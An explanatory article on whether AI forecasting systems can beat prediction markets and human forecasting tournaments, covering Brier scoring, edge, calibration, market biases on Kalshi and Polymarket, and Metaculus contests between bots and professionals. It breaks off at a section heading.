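# Where AI forecasts can beat crowds, and where that can be verified

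## What does it mean to beat a crowd, and what makes a question thin or deep?

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that states how likely an event is. For example, a forecaster might give a probability of 0.70 that a central bank raises its interest rate at its next meeting, or 0.02 that a government falls before June. As Li, Li and Cong (2026) note in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 both favor yes but express very different confidence, which a plain yes or no would leave out. Companies, governments and investors often rely on crowd forecasts, each of which is a single probability drawn from many people. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce probability forecasts too, often for less than a dollar a question. To tell whether a model's forecast is better than the crowd's, we need to know where crowd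 forecasts come from and how to score them.

Some crowd forecasts come from prediction markets, which the Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets* (2026) describes as exchanges for event contracts, whose payout depends on whether a specified event occurs. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) explains that the buyer of a usual contract pays less than a dollar and receives one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. The exchange takes no side, so every buyer needs a seller. A trader who believes the chance is 75% expects to make 15 cents on a contract that costs 60 cents, and buying by such traders pushes the price up until sellers match them. A price of 60 cents therefore implies a probability of roughly 60%, though fees and traders' appetite for risk also move prices, and the accuracy of real prices has to be checked against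 outcomes.

Other crowd forecasts come from tournaments, in which people state probabilities on the same questions and organisers score them once the outcomes are known. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes the best-known one, which the research arm of the US intelligence community ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed on hundreds of geopolitical, economic and military questions, most of which resolved (had their outcome settled) within a year. One question was whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. According to *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, thousands of forecasters made over a million forecasts.

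The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, trained volunteers to avoid common reasoning errors, put them in groups and tuned the formula that combined their answers. It also picked out the top 2% of its volunteers each year and called them superforecasters, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate two years in a row, whereas people who had only been lucky would have tended to fall back toward the average. Developers of AI forecasters use superforecasters as a benchmark because their accuracy lasted.

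### Scoring a probability

A single forecast is hard to grade. If someone gives rain a 30% chance and it rains, the forecast may still have been a good one. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome over many questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.80 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Answering 0.5 to every question scores exactly 0.25.

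The squaring has a purpose. Suppose the true probability is q and the forecaster reports p. With probability q the penalty is (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q it is p². Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, work out the average:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't control the second term. The first is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. Someone who believes the probability is 0.70 expects a score of 0.21 if they report it, and 0.25 if they exaggerate to 0.90. Trading profit lacks this property. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that profit also depends on the size and timing of bets, so a trader with good probabilities can lose money.

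Because q(1 − q) shrinks as q nears 0 or 1, a good score is easier to get on some questions than on others. If only five in a hundred events on a list come true, a person who answers 5% every time, without reading the questions, scores 0.0475. To measure how much this matters for AI, Li and colleagues gave six language models questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no web access, and compared them with a constant forecast equal to the share of events that happened. On questions that resolved after a mid-2025 cutoff, the constant forecast scored 0.216 and four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Someone who knew nothing about any individual question could therefore have achieved more than half of the Claude models' apparent improvement over a coin flip, which scores 0.25.

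### Edge

The remedy is to score the crowd and the forecaster on the same questions and subtract the forecaster's Brier score from the crowd's. The difference, called the edge, is positive if the forecaster beats the crowd and zero if the forecaster copies it.

Say a market price is 0.60 and an AI forecasts 0.80. If the event happens, the market's squared-error penalty is 0.16 and the AI's is 0.04, so the AI does better by 0.12. If it doesn't happen, the penalties are 0.36 and 0.64, so the AI does worse by 0.28. If the true probability is q, the AI's average edge is 0.12q − 0.28(1 − q), or 0.40q − 0.28, which is positive only if q exceeds 0.70.

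That threshold is the midpoint between the two forecasts. For any pair of forecasts, the AI gains on average only when the true probability is closer to its forecast than to the crowd's. An AI can therefore be right that the crowd is too high or too low and still lose on average. If the true probability is 0.66, the market is too low, as the AI implied, but the AI's forecast is too high by a larger margin, so its average edge is negative.

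The possible gains are also small. If the AI's 0.80 is exactly right, its average edge is the squared distance between the two forecasts, 0.04, but the result on any one question is either +0.12 or −0.28. Over a handful of questions, luck affects the score more than skill does, so proving an edge takes hundreds of questions.

An edge is also hard to interpret without knowing which crowd it was measured against. In Tetlock's summary of the Good Judgment Project, quoted by AI Impacts, ordinary volunteers working in teams did about 10% better than the crowd as a whole, markets did about 20% better than those teams, and superforecasters in teams did 15% to 30% better than the markets. An AI system could therefore clearly beat a simple average of volunteers without beating a market.

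### Calibration and discrimination

Two forecasters with the same Brier score can have different faults. To see them, sort the forecasts into bins, with everything near 10% in one, everything near 20% in the next, and so on. The score then splits into three parts:

Brier score = outcome uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Outcome uncertainty is the share of events that happened times the share that did not, and it belongs to the questions alone. Calibration error is the average squared gap, across bins, between the stated probability and how often the events in that bin came true. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each bin's frequency and the overall frequency, so it measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not. (Many papers call it "resolution" or "refinement".)

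Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100, which makes outcome uncertainty 0.21. A forecaster who says 30% every morning has no calibration error and no discrimination, and scores 0.21. A second forecaster says 10% on 60 days, 6 of them wet, and 60% on the other 40, 24 of them wet. These forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, but unlike the first forecaster's, they help people decide which days to take an umbrella. Their discrimination is 0.06, which lowers the score to 0.15.

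Real AI systems show a similar pattern. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI agents on about 1,400 questions from late 2025. The agent built on Grok 4.20 had the lowest calibration error of the four, 0.003, but the worst Brier score, 0.165, because its discrimination was only 0.039. The agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had a slightly higher calibration error, 0.005, but also higher discrimination, 0.073, and a better Brier score, 0.131.

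When an AI and a crowd answer the same questions, they face the same outcome uncertainty, so the AI can beat the crowd only through better calibration, better discrimination or some mix of the two. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that leading models were better calibrated than market prices but had similar Brier scores, which suggests that the prices were at least as good at separating likely events from unlikely ones. Calibration is easier to improve, because a developer can use a record of past forecasts to correct a habitual bias with arithmetic, while better discrimination requires knowing something about the case at hand.

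### What "thin" can mean

A question is deep if many informed people, or much money, have already shaped the crowd forecast. It is thin if few informed people and little money have done so, or if no crowd forecast exists. Thinness is a lack of attention, which is easily confused with two other kinds of scarcity. There may be little evidence about the event, however diligently a researcher looks. Or there may be few outcomes to learn from, because comparable events seldom finish or take decades to do so. A field with so few outcomes is a low-feedback domain.

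What an AI could add depends on whether a question is short of attention, evidence or outcomes. If few people have studied a question but there is plenty of evidence, some public information may be unused, and an AI can benefit from it because it doesn't tire of reading. More reading doesn't help when there is little evidence. When there are few outcomes to check forecasts against, a forecaster might be excellent but have no way to show it.

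| Question | Attention and money | Evidence | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A central bank's next rate decision | Very large | Plentiful | Several a year, known within weeks |
| An obscure regulatory ruling | Almost none | Moderate: filings, deadlines, past rulings | Many, if someone writes the questions |
| A large company's revenue in two years | Analysts and investors, but rarely a stated probability | Good for this year, weak for the year after | Many companies, a long wait |
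| Human extinction by 2100 | Much argument, no usable price | Indirect | None |

The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decision is about as deep as questions get. Struct's *No change in Fed interest rates after January 2026 meeting*, a market-data page, lists $198 million of trading by 35,028 traders on that decision. Diercks and colleagues describe other sources of opinion on Fed rate decisions, including futures prices and a regular survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. But a related question, whether the Fed would hold rates at that meeting with exactly two members dissenting, was thin. Struct's *Will the January 2026 FOMC decision result in no change* shows $10,000 of trading by 81 traders. Speeches, minutes and past votes bore on both questions, so the second had plenty of evidence but little money or attention.

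Traders' money does not go where forecasts would be most useful, either. The Congressional Research Service puts trading on Kalshi, a large US prediction market, at $39.7 billion in the year to February 2026, with roughly 87% of it on sports. An agency's ruling on a minor permit attracts no such interest. But there are many such rulings, and many resolve within months, so anyone willing to write the questions can collect outcomes. About 23% of the questions that Liptay and colleagues used are about regulatory and policy actions. Their questions came from a pool of 1,499 that FutureSearch generated automatically from news articles and from the reasoning behind revenue forecasts for large US companies.

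Company revenue is an in-between case. Analysts follow large firms closely, and share prices reflect what investors expect, but people seldom publish a probability that revenue will exceed a given figure two years out. Hundreds of companies report revenue, but when a recession lowers most of their results together, we learn much less from them than from the same number of independent results.

Human extinction poses a different kind of difficulty. People have argued about it at length, but a contract that paid out on extinction could never pay a living holder, so its price could not be interpreted like that of a rate contract. There are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if extinction happened.

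### How an AI forecasting system works

A bare language model can answer a forecasting question from memory, as the models in Li and colleagues' test did. The stronger systems add a procedure that begins by breaking the question into smaller ones. If the question is whether a regulator will approve a merger by March, the sub-questions might be what the statutory deadline is, how often the regulator has met past deadlines and whether anyone has objected. A system from Cassi AI led the July 2026 rankings on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. According to ForecastBench, that system starts by writing sub-questions and search queries, retrieving current material and filtering it for relevance and date.

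Search works better when each query can depend on the last result. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) ran a backtest, meaning a test on questions whose outcomes the testers already knew but tried to hide from the model. Their forecaster's score improved from 0.123 without search to 0.117 with a fixed set of queries to the better of two search services, and to 0.114 when it could choose each query based on earlier results. The agents of Liptay and colleagues, which also searched step by step, typically read 5 to 20 pages in full and took five or six minutes per question, which cost $0.14 to $0.55.

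The system also has to keep track of what it has learned. In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), the model starts at a probability of 0.5 and, after every search, rewrites a short record of its current probability, its confidence, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. When Murphy removed parts of the system one at a time, accuracy fell by 3.0 points without the written record and by 4.6 without web search, on a 100-point scale derived from the Brier score.

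One run is not enough, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Liptay and colleagues ran an agent eight times on each of 200 hard questions, and on 38% of them, some runs gave a probability above 50% and others below. Developers therefore run several forecasts independently and combine them. Even a plain average helps, because its squared error is never larger than the average of the individual squared errors. If two runs give 0.60 and 0.90 and the event happens, their squared errors average 0.085, while the squared error of their mean, 0.75, is 0.0625. Different models make partly different mistakes, and in Liptay and colleagues' test, the average of four agents scored 0.125, against 0.130 for the best agent alone.

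When Alur and colleagues asked a language model to read all the forecasts and choose a final number, it did worse than the simple average because it gave too much weight to outliers. They had more success with a supervisor that looks for points on which the runs disagree and searches further to settle them, for instance by checking a disputed fact.

The last step adjusts the forecast probability. Alur and colleagues found that language models' forecasts stay too close to 0.5, giving perhaps 0.60 where 0.85 would be right. The common correction, Platt scaling, converts the probability to odds and raises them to a power fitted to past forecasts and their outcomes. A power of 1.5, for example, turns 0.80 (odds of 4 to 1) into 0.89 (8 to 1), and 0.20 into 0.11.

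The benefit of this correction varies. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that it improved the Brier score of competing bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, whereas Murphy saw almost no effect on a system that was presumably already well calibrated. Fitting the correction requires resolved questions, and a low-feedback domain has none. A developer who fits it on short-term questions instead is assuming that the model's bias is the same on those questions as in the low-feedback domain.

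Some systems also receive the market price before they answer. That makes sense for anyone who wants the best available forecast, but a system can then match the market's accuracy by repeating the price, without adding any information. Thin questions may have no market price to repeat.

### A strong standard or room to improve

The more accurate a crowd is, the less a forecaster can gain over it. Even a forecaster who always knows the true probability can gain, on average, no more than the square of the crowd's error. On 4 December 2026, Kalshi traders gave a 95% chance that US interest rates would rise five days later, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi traders price 95% chance of Fed rate rise in December* (2026). If the true probability was 97%, knowing this would have given an average edge of 0.0004, far too little to detect from the handful of such decisions in a year.

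Now suppose that a few dozen traders have left a neglected question at 50% when the public record supports 80%. A perfect forecaster's average edge is 0.09, more than two hundred times as large. But beating a few dozen inattentive traders is weak evidence that a forecaster can beat well-informed people. If nobody has priced a regulatory ruling, edge can't be calculated, and the AI has to be compared with a constant forecast or another AI. For a question about revenue in two years, the examiner also has to wait for the result. A question about extinction by 2100 has no market to beat and no outcome that could be used to score the forecast.

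## How accurate are market prices, and are thin markets easier to beat?

Trading volume can't fully explain how accurate prediction market prices are, because some heavily traded prices are wrong in a predictable direction. Many people believe that prices are accurate where trading is heavy and poor where it is light. If that were so, a forecaster who wanted an edge should look for thin markets, which are common. Half of the 210,608 Kalshi contracts studied in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) had 47 trades or fewer.

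### How trading corrects a price, and what gets in the way

Traders who think a price is too low push it up by buying, until it reaches their own estimate or they run out of money. According to the marginal-trader hypothesis, prices can therefore be accurate even if the typical trader knows nothing, as long as someone who is informed has enough money, and enough to gain, to outweigh everyone else.

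Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, studied Kalshi's records from the 2024 US election and found that 86% of the traders were men and half were under 30. People who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. But people with more than 100 trades supplied 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to how their home areas voted. Casual bettors can also make prices more accurate, because informed traders need someone to profit from.

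Fees are the simplest of several things that can keep informed traders away. Kalshi charges 0.07 × p(1 − p) dollars per contract, rounded up, where p is the price in dollars. At a price of 50 cents, the fee is 1.75 cents before rounding. A trader who thinks the true probability is 51% would expect to lose money by buying at that price, so the price can stay a point or two off.

Waiting for a contract to resolve also costs traders the interest they could earn elsewhere. Say a contract costs 95 cents, resolves in a year and has a 98% chance of paying out. The expected gain is 3 cents, or about 3.2%. On an exchange that pays no interest, a trader who can earn 4% in a bank has no reason to buy the contract, but would if it resolved tomorrow.

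Traders can win little in a small market, even when the price is badly wrong. The 24 contracts on individual House of Representatives districts that Kalshi opened six days before the 2024 election drew $236,000, an average of just under $10,000 each. Few people would spend days studying a district for a share of that. Exchange rules can also limit winnings. PredictIt, a small exchange with academic origins, limited each trader to $850 per contract. Someone who spent the full $850 at 50 cents on an outcome with a true 60% chance would expect to make $170.

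These obstacles matter most when many of the other traders bet for fun or out of loyalty, because such bets would normally attract informed traders to the other side. On PredictIt in 2016, where the cap kept large traders out, registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Donald Trump, compared with 36% for registered Democrats.

### Prices that are wrong in a predictable direction

Le used 353 million trades on 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts, up to the end of 2025, to compare prices with outcomes. For each combination of subject, time to resolution and trade size, Le estimated a slope, b, that shows how far to stretch the prices to match what happened. Leaving aside a separate correction for prices that are too high or too low overall, the formula is:

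corrected odds = (odds implied by the price)^b

This is the same as the Platt scaling that developers apply to language models. A slope of 1 means prices need no stretching. A slope above 1 means they are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. The table gives some of Le's slopes for Kalshi, with the Brier score for each subject.

| Subject | 12–24 hours before resolution | 2 days to a week | Over a month | Brier score, all periods |
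|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 0.119 |
| Sports | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 | 0.185 |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 | 0.174 |
| Finance | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 0.156 |
| Weather | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 0.172 |
| Entertainment | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.160 |

Political prices stand out for being too close to 50%. When a political contract traded at 70 cents a few days before resolution, the event's probability was about 83%. That figure comes from raising the odds implied by the price, 7 to 3, to the power 1.83. More trading doesn't seem to fix the bias. Polymarket had nine times as many political trades as Kalshi, and its political prices were also too close to 50%, with an average slope of 1.45.

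In most subjects, prices more than a month from resolution were also too close to 50%. Traders' reluctance to tie up their money could explain this, though Le's data can't establish the cause. Short-term weather prices were too far from 50%, perhaps because traders overreact to forecasts.

Trade size mattered mainly in politics. On Kalshi, political trades of more than 100 contracts had a slope of 1.74, against 1.19 for single-contract trades, so the larger trades happened at less accurate prices. Le suggests that committed people on both sides may hold the price near the middle. The gap was smaller on Polymarket, and could be chance once Le accounted for trades in the same market sharing an outcome. The same adjustment showed that about half of the variation in slopes between categories was estimation noise, though politics remained an outlier.

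Political prices had the worst calibration of the six subjects but the best Brier score, because they were usually on the right side of 50%, even though they were too close to it. Sports prices were almost perfectly calibrated but had the worst Brier score, because games are hard to predict.

If a political price is 70% and the correct probability is 83%, someone who stretches the price by formula gains an average edge of 0.017 without knowing anything about politics. A human or AI forecaster who claims an edge on political questions should therefore have to beat the stretched price as well as the raw one. Le leaves open whether the slopes are stable over time, so a fair comparison would fit them on earlier questions only.

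### Long shots

The favorite–longshot bias, first documented at racetracks, is a tendency for prices to be too close to 50%, which makes unlikely outcomes too expensive and likely ones too cheap. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for it in 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026 by calculating what each purchase would have returned if the buyer had held it until the question resolved. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3% of the money spent, while purchases at 90 cents or more gained 0.8%.

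Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that buyers of long shots lost the most in contracts where the most money had already changed hands, the opposite of what we would expect if trading removed mispricing. They sorted purchases into four groups by the amount previously traded in the same contract. From the least traded group to the most, buyers of long shots lost 4.08%, 6.53%, 4.15% and 28.72%. A separate regression, which adjusted for subject, price and how long the contract ran, also linked more previous trading to lower returns on long shots.

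The figure of 28.72% is uncertain. The study gives no confidence intervals for the four groups, and the interval around the overall loss of 19.3% runs from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%, because a few events attracted much of the money. The result also depends on how the average is weighted. Long shots lost 6.3% when every contract counted equally but gained 4.1% when every event did. In sports, they didn't lose money. Still, the study does show that long shots can be overpriced even when trading is heavy.

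The 19.3% loss on long shots also reflects only a small forecasting error. The average long shot cost 1.17 cents and was worth about 0.94 cents, so its price overstated the probability by less than a quarter of a percentage point. A forecaster who corrected this perfectly would improve their Brier score by about 0.000005. The largest errors in probability were in the middle of the range. Contracts bought at around 35 cents paid out about 6 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and those bought at around 60 cents paid out about 7 points more often.

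The same arithmetic helps explain why nobody corrects the prices of long shots. A trader who bets against one at the average price puts up almost 99 cents for an expected gain of 0.23 cents before fees. In *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, Qiu and Qiu (2026) found in earlier data that temperature long shots were slightly overpriced a day or two ahead. They then simulated 11,924 bets against such long shots in July 2026. The bets won 97.8% of the time but lost 0.23% after fees, because each loss wiped out dozens of small wins.

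Tied-up money may not be the main reason, though. In some Polymarket events with several possible winners, traders can use the same dollar to bet against more than one of them. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe expected smaller losses on long shots in these events but found larger ones, 25.8% compared with 9.8% elsewhere. However, the events differ in other ways, and both estimates are imprecise.

### When more trading slows a price down

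In *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (2008), Paul Tetlock had already questioned the value of busy markets. (He is a finance economist, not the psychologist Philip Tetlock of the Good Judgment Project.) He studied liquidity, which is how easily people can trade large amounts without moving the price, on the TradeSports exchange. From 2003 to 2006, his program recorded prices about every half hour for contracts on one-day events, such as a baseball game or the day's change in the Dow Jones index. He measured liquidity by the gap between the best offers to buy and sell, the number of offers near the current price, and trading volume.

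On all three measures, the favorite–longshot bias was about as large in liquid markets as in illiquid ones. Prices in liquid markets also tended to be closer to 50%, so they were less informative about who would win, but that could be because people trade more while a game is still close. To avoid this problem, Tetlock looked at changes in liquidity unrelated to the event itself. For example, when sports trading was busy, liquidity in the stock-index markets fell, perhaps because some traders were distracted. Index prices then became more informative.

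His explanation is that standing offers, which traders leave on the exchange for others to accept, slow the price's response to news. Suppose there are many offers to sell a team's contract at 60 cents, and the team scores, which raises its chance of winning to 75%. Traders watching the game buy at 60 cents, but the price can't rise until they have bought all of those contracts. The more contracts there are on offer, the longer that takes.

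The trading records fit this account. During events, after a burst of trades, people who accepted standing offers earned a little over 1% on average, at the expense of those who had posted them. Before events began, the people who posted the offers had the advantage, also by about 1%. When there was no news, standing offers helped by keeping uninformed bets from moving the price.

Tetlock's finding doesn't show that very thin markets are accurate, because he left out markets with less than $100 of trading or a gap of more than 10 points between the best offers to buy and sell. He reasoned that these markets had no well-established price to test. He also studied contracts that lasted a day, and a delay of minutes matters little on a question that takes months to resolve.

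*Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), which covers 1.2 billion trades on Polymarket, reports worse Brier scores in markets with more "toxic" order flow, meaning trades in which one side probably knows more than the other. Standing offers could be slowing price changes there too, but informed traders may also prefer uncertain questions, where their knowledge is worth more.

### Does heavier trading go with better forecasts?

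Comparing the Brier scores of heavily and lightly traded markets is misleading, because some questions are easier than others. Kalshi's contracts on the national presidential race drew $168 million in 2024 and scored 0.185. Its 56 contracts on individual states and districts drew $48 million and scored a better 0.041. They scored better because most states were never in doubt, not because they drew less money.

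Timing causes a similar problem. In Kalshi's election markets, traders placed 63% of the money in the last five days of the campaign. If trading volume rises as the outcome becomes clear, prices weighted toward busy periods will look accurate even if trading does nothing to improve them.

Both problems shrink if we compare the market with another forecaster on the same questions and days. Crane and Strumpf did this with two models based largely on polls.

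| 2024 contests | Money traded on Kalshi | Kalshi | FiveThirtyEight | The Economist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National presidential race | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.252 | 0.252 |
| 56 state and district presidential contracts | $48 million | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.046 |
| 19 Senate races | $10 million | 0.090 | 0.094 | 0.108 |
| 24 House districts | $236,000 | 0.241 | 0.192 | no forecast |

Kalshi beat the models where there was a lot of money and lost to FiveThirtyEight in the House, where there was very little. This fits the common belief that thin markets are easier to beat, but it rests on fewer independent outcomes than the table might lead readers to think. The national race is a single event. A model that stays at 50% scores 0.25 whoever wins, while Kalshi's average price for Trump, about 57%, scored better because he won. If he had lost, it would have scored worse, at about 0.33. The House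 comparison covers only six days, and Crane and Strumpf warn that it is too small to separate the effect of a thin market from a bad week.

A broader analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026) used 5,703 resolved Kalshi and Polymarket markets that its author judged potentially useful. He runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts and so competes with these markets. He took prices 7, 30 and 90 days before resolution, which reduces the timing problem. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with higher volume were more accurate. He found no significant link in shorter markets. Differences in difficulty could still explain part of the result for long markets, since traders don't choose questions at random.

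A small exchange can also look more accurate than it is if its contests are easier to predict. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites a study by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets from the 2024 election. PredictIt had the least money and the tightest limits, but its prices favored the correct outcome more often than those on Kalshi (78%) or Polymarket (67%). However, the exchanges didn't list the same contests. When Crane and Strumpf compared PredictIt with Kalshi on the same contests and days, PredictIt did worse in the national race, scoring 0.219 to Kalshi's 0.185 (lower is better), and slightly worse in Georgia and Wisconsin, 0.193 to 0.182. The two were nearly equal on two Senate races.

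I would not read much into any one of these comparisons. Together they suggest that higher trading volume makes prices more accurate in markets that run for months, but nobody has cleanly separated the size of that effect from the effect of question difficulty.

### Prices against professional economists

Economic data are a cleaner test because professionals publish forecasts of the same numbers. Diercks and colleagues compared Kalshi with the Bloomberg consensus, a survey of economists, on releases since 2022. On the day of release, the average forecast implied by Kalshi prices missed headline inflation by 0.069 percentage points, against 0.081 for the economists. For core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, both missed by 0.070. For unemployment, Kalshi missed by 0.117 and the economists by 0.109.

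Kalshi and the economists were close to tied. Diercks and colleagues made 18 comparisons on the three series, using different summaries of the Kalshi prices and different measures of error. Kalshi was significantly more accurate at the 10% level in three of them, all on headline inflation, but chance alone would produce about two significant differences. The economists were not significantly more accurate in any.

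Kalshi's interest-rate forecasts about 150 days ahead were roughly as accurate as those in the New York Fed's survey of professionals. On the day of each Fed meeting, the outcome Kalshi traders thought most likely was always right, while forecasts from futures prices missed by an average of 0.01 percentage points. Most of that difference comes from the September 2024 meeting, when Kalshi traders leaned toward the half-point cut that the Fed then made.

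Traders can look up the economists' forecasts and the futures prices before they bet, so they need no special insight to match them. But using those sources also makes the market price hard to beat. The government publishes inflation to the nearest tenth of a point, and the market's typical error is smaller than that. A better forecast would need information that neither the economists nor the traders had used.

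### When a price can be beaten

A thinly traded market is beatable only if traders have ignored useful information or left a habitual bias uncorrected. Traders in the House district markets probably ignored useful information, since FiveThirtyEight's forecasts were public. Political prices show a habitual bias even in busy markets. Such errors last longer when fees, betting limits or a long wait make them unprofitable to correct. A thinly traded contract on an easy question may have no error to exploit.

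Even a badly mispriced thin market may not pay much. Crane and Strumpf calculated that a trader who followed FiveThirtyEight in the House districts would have earned 58 cents per dollar before fees. But their imaginary trader bought one contract per district per day, or 139 contracts at less than a dollar each. Someone who tried to invest $1,000 in every district would have made up about a tenth of all the trading there, and their purchases would have raised the prices they paid.

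A market may not even have one clear price. Suppose the best offer to buy is 40 cents, the best offer to sell is 60 cents and the true probability is 58%. On average, a forecaster who says 58% would beat the midpoint of 50% by 0.0064 in Brier score, but would lose money by buying at 60 cents. If the researcher instead uses the last trade, and it is three weeks old, the forecaster may win just by having read the news since.

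Finally, thin markets often come in groups whose outcomes share a cause. A recession can lower many companies' revenues, and a national swing toward one party can shift many House races. To show that they can beat thin markets, forecasters therefore need many questions spread over different events and dates, with prices recorded at the time of each forecast.

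## Have AI systems matched the best human forecasters in tournaments?

On tournament questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems now score about as well as the best human forecasters. Professionals were still clearly ahead in mid-2025. Tournaments are easier to interpret than markets because everyone states a probability on the same question by a known deadline, and there are no fees, betting limits or stale prices. But two results from the summer of 2026 seem to conflict. A team of professionals finished slightly ahead of a team of AI systems in one contest on Metaculus, while AI systems took first and second place in another contest.

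### Ten professionals against ten bots

Since 2024, Metaculus has held six contests between professional forecasters and bots, which are programs that research and answer questions on their own. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyzes the spring 2026 contest. Metaculus gave 173 bots about 300 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. It also gave a random third of the questions to ten professionals with excellent records on the platform. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered during the last hour and a half of those three days, without seeing the professionals' forecasts.

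Metaculus then compared the ten professionals, as a team, with the ten bots that had done best on the other two thirds of the questions. If it had picked the bots by their results on the shared questions, the team would have included some that were merely lucky on them. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The score for a question is:

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professional team's probability)

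Both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. If the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 66%, the score is −9.5. A score of zero is a tie, and a positive score means the bots did better. Unlike the Brier score, this measure has no limit on the penalty for a confident mistake, so a few questions can determine a season's result. In spring 2026, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions but barely won overall, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

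| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, relative to the professionals' |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% lower |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1.2% lower |
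| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.3% lower |

The last column converts the average score back into a ratio of probabilities. In spring 2025, if the professionals gave 70% to something that then happened, the bots typically gave it about 57%. A year later, they would have given it about 69%.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer 2026 gap. If the two teams were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 94% of the time. The contest therefore gives almost no reason to think that either team was better. The summer result was closer to a tie than the spring result, but it was less precise, because the interval implied by its p-value (shown in the table) is wider. The bots' improvement between the two seasons was also well within the range of chance, with a p-value of 0.784.

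The large change came between mid-2025 and early 2026, when Metaculus held no contests against professionals. Better language models partly explain it. In spring 2026, the ten best-placed outside developers who answered a Metaculus survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later model in the series. The procedures that developers build around the models also seem to matter more than they did. Metaculus enters its own bots, which run a search and then a fixed prompt of about 30 lines. The best one came 2nd out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th out of 173 in spring 2026, so a good model with a simple prompt no longer keeps up with the leaders.

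The professionals do better in a ranking of individuals. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Wilson warns that rankings like this are less reliable than the team comparison, because with more individuals, luck is more likely to put one of them in the wrong place.

The spring ranking also penalized missed questions, since it added up each forecaster's points. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut had an average score that would have put it fifth, among the professionals, but it came 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. The professionals missed almost none, so some of their lead over individual bots came from answering more questions rather than from forecasting more accurately.

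Combining forecasts narrowed the bots' gap with the professionals. Against the professional team in spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51, while groups of two to ten bots scored around −2. The professionals may have had less to gain from combining their final answers because they had already read one another's.

### Why 274 bots did worse than ten

A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08, about as badly as the best ten bots did in 2024. This may seem odd if combining forecasts helps.

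Averaging removes only the errors that forecasters don't share. Suppose that n forecasters are equally good and unbiased, and that the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is r. Then the expected squared error of their average, as a fraction of one forecaster's, is:

r + (1 − r)/n

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.6, averaging ten forecasts reduces the squared error to 0.64 of a single forecast's, and averaging 274 reduces it to 0.60. So even if the other 264 bots had been as good as the best ten, adding them would have improved the forecast only slightly. Bots' errors are likely to be highly correlated, because many bots run the same few language models and search the same news.

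The other 264 bots were also worse forecasters. The median of 274 bots is roughly a typical bot's forecast, and that bot may run on an old model or do little research. More than 60 of the spring entries were Metaculus's own bots, many differing only in their model. In that contest, team performance fell as teams grew beyond about ten bots and leveled off at around 50.

Only the best AI systems, picked by their record, have caught up with the professionals. This comparison is fair because Metaculus also picks its professionals by their record. But someone who uses an arbitrary AI forecaster, or averages the available forecasts, shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

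### The Metaculus Cup

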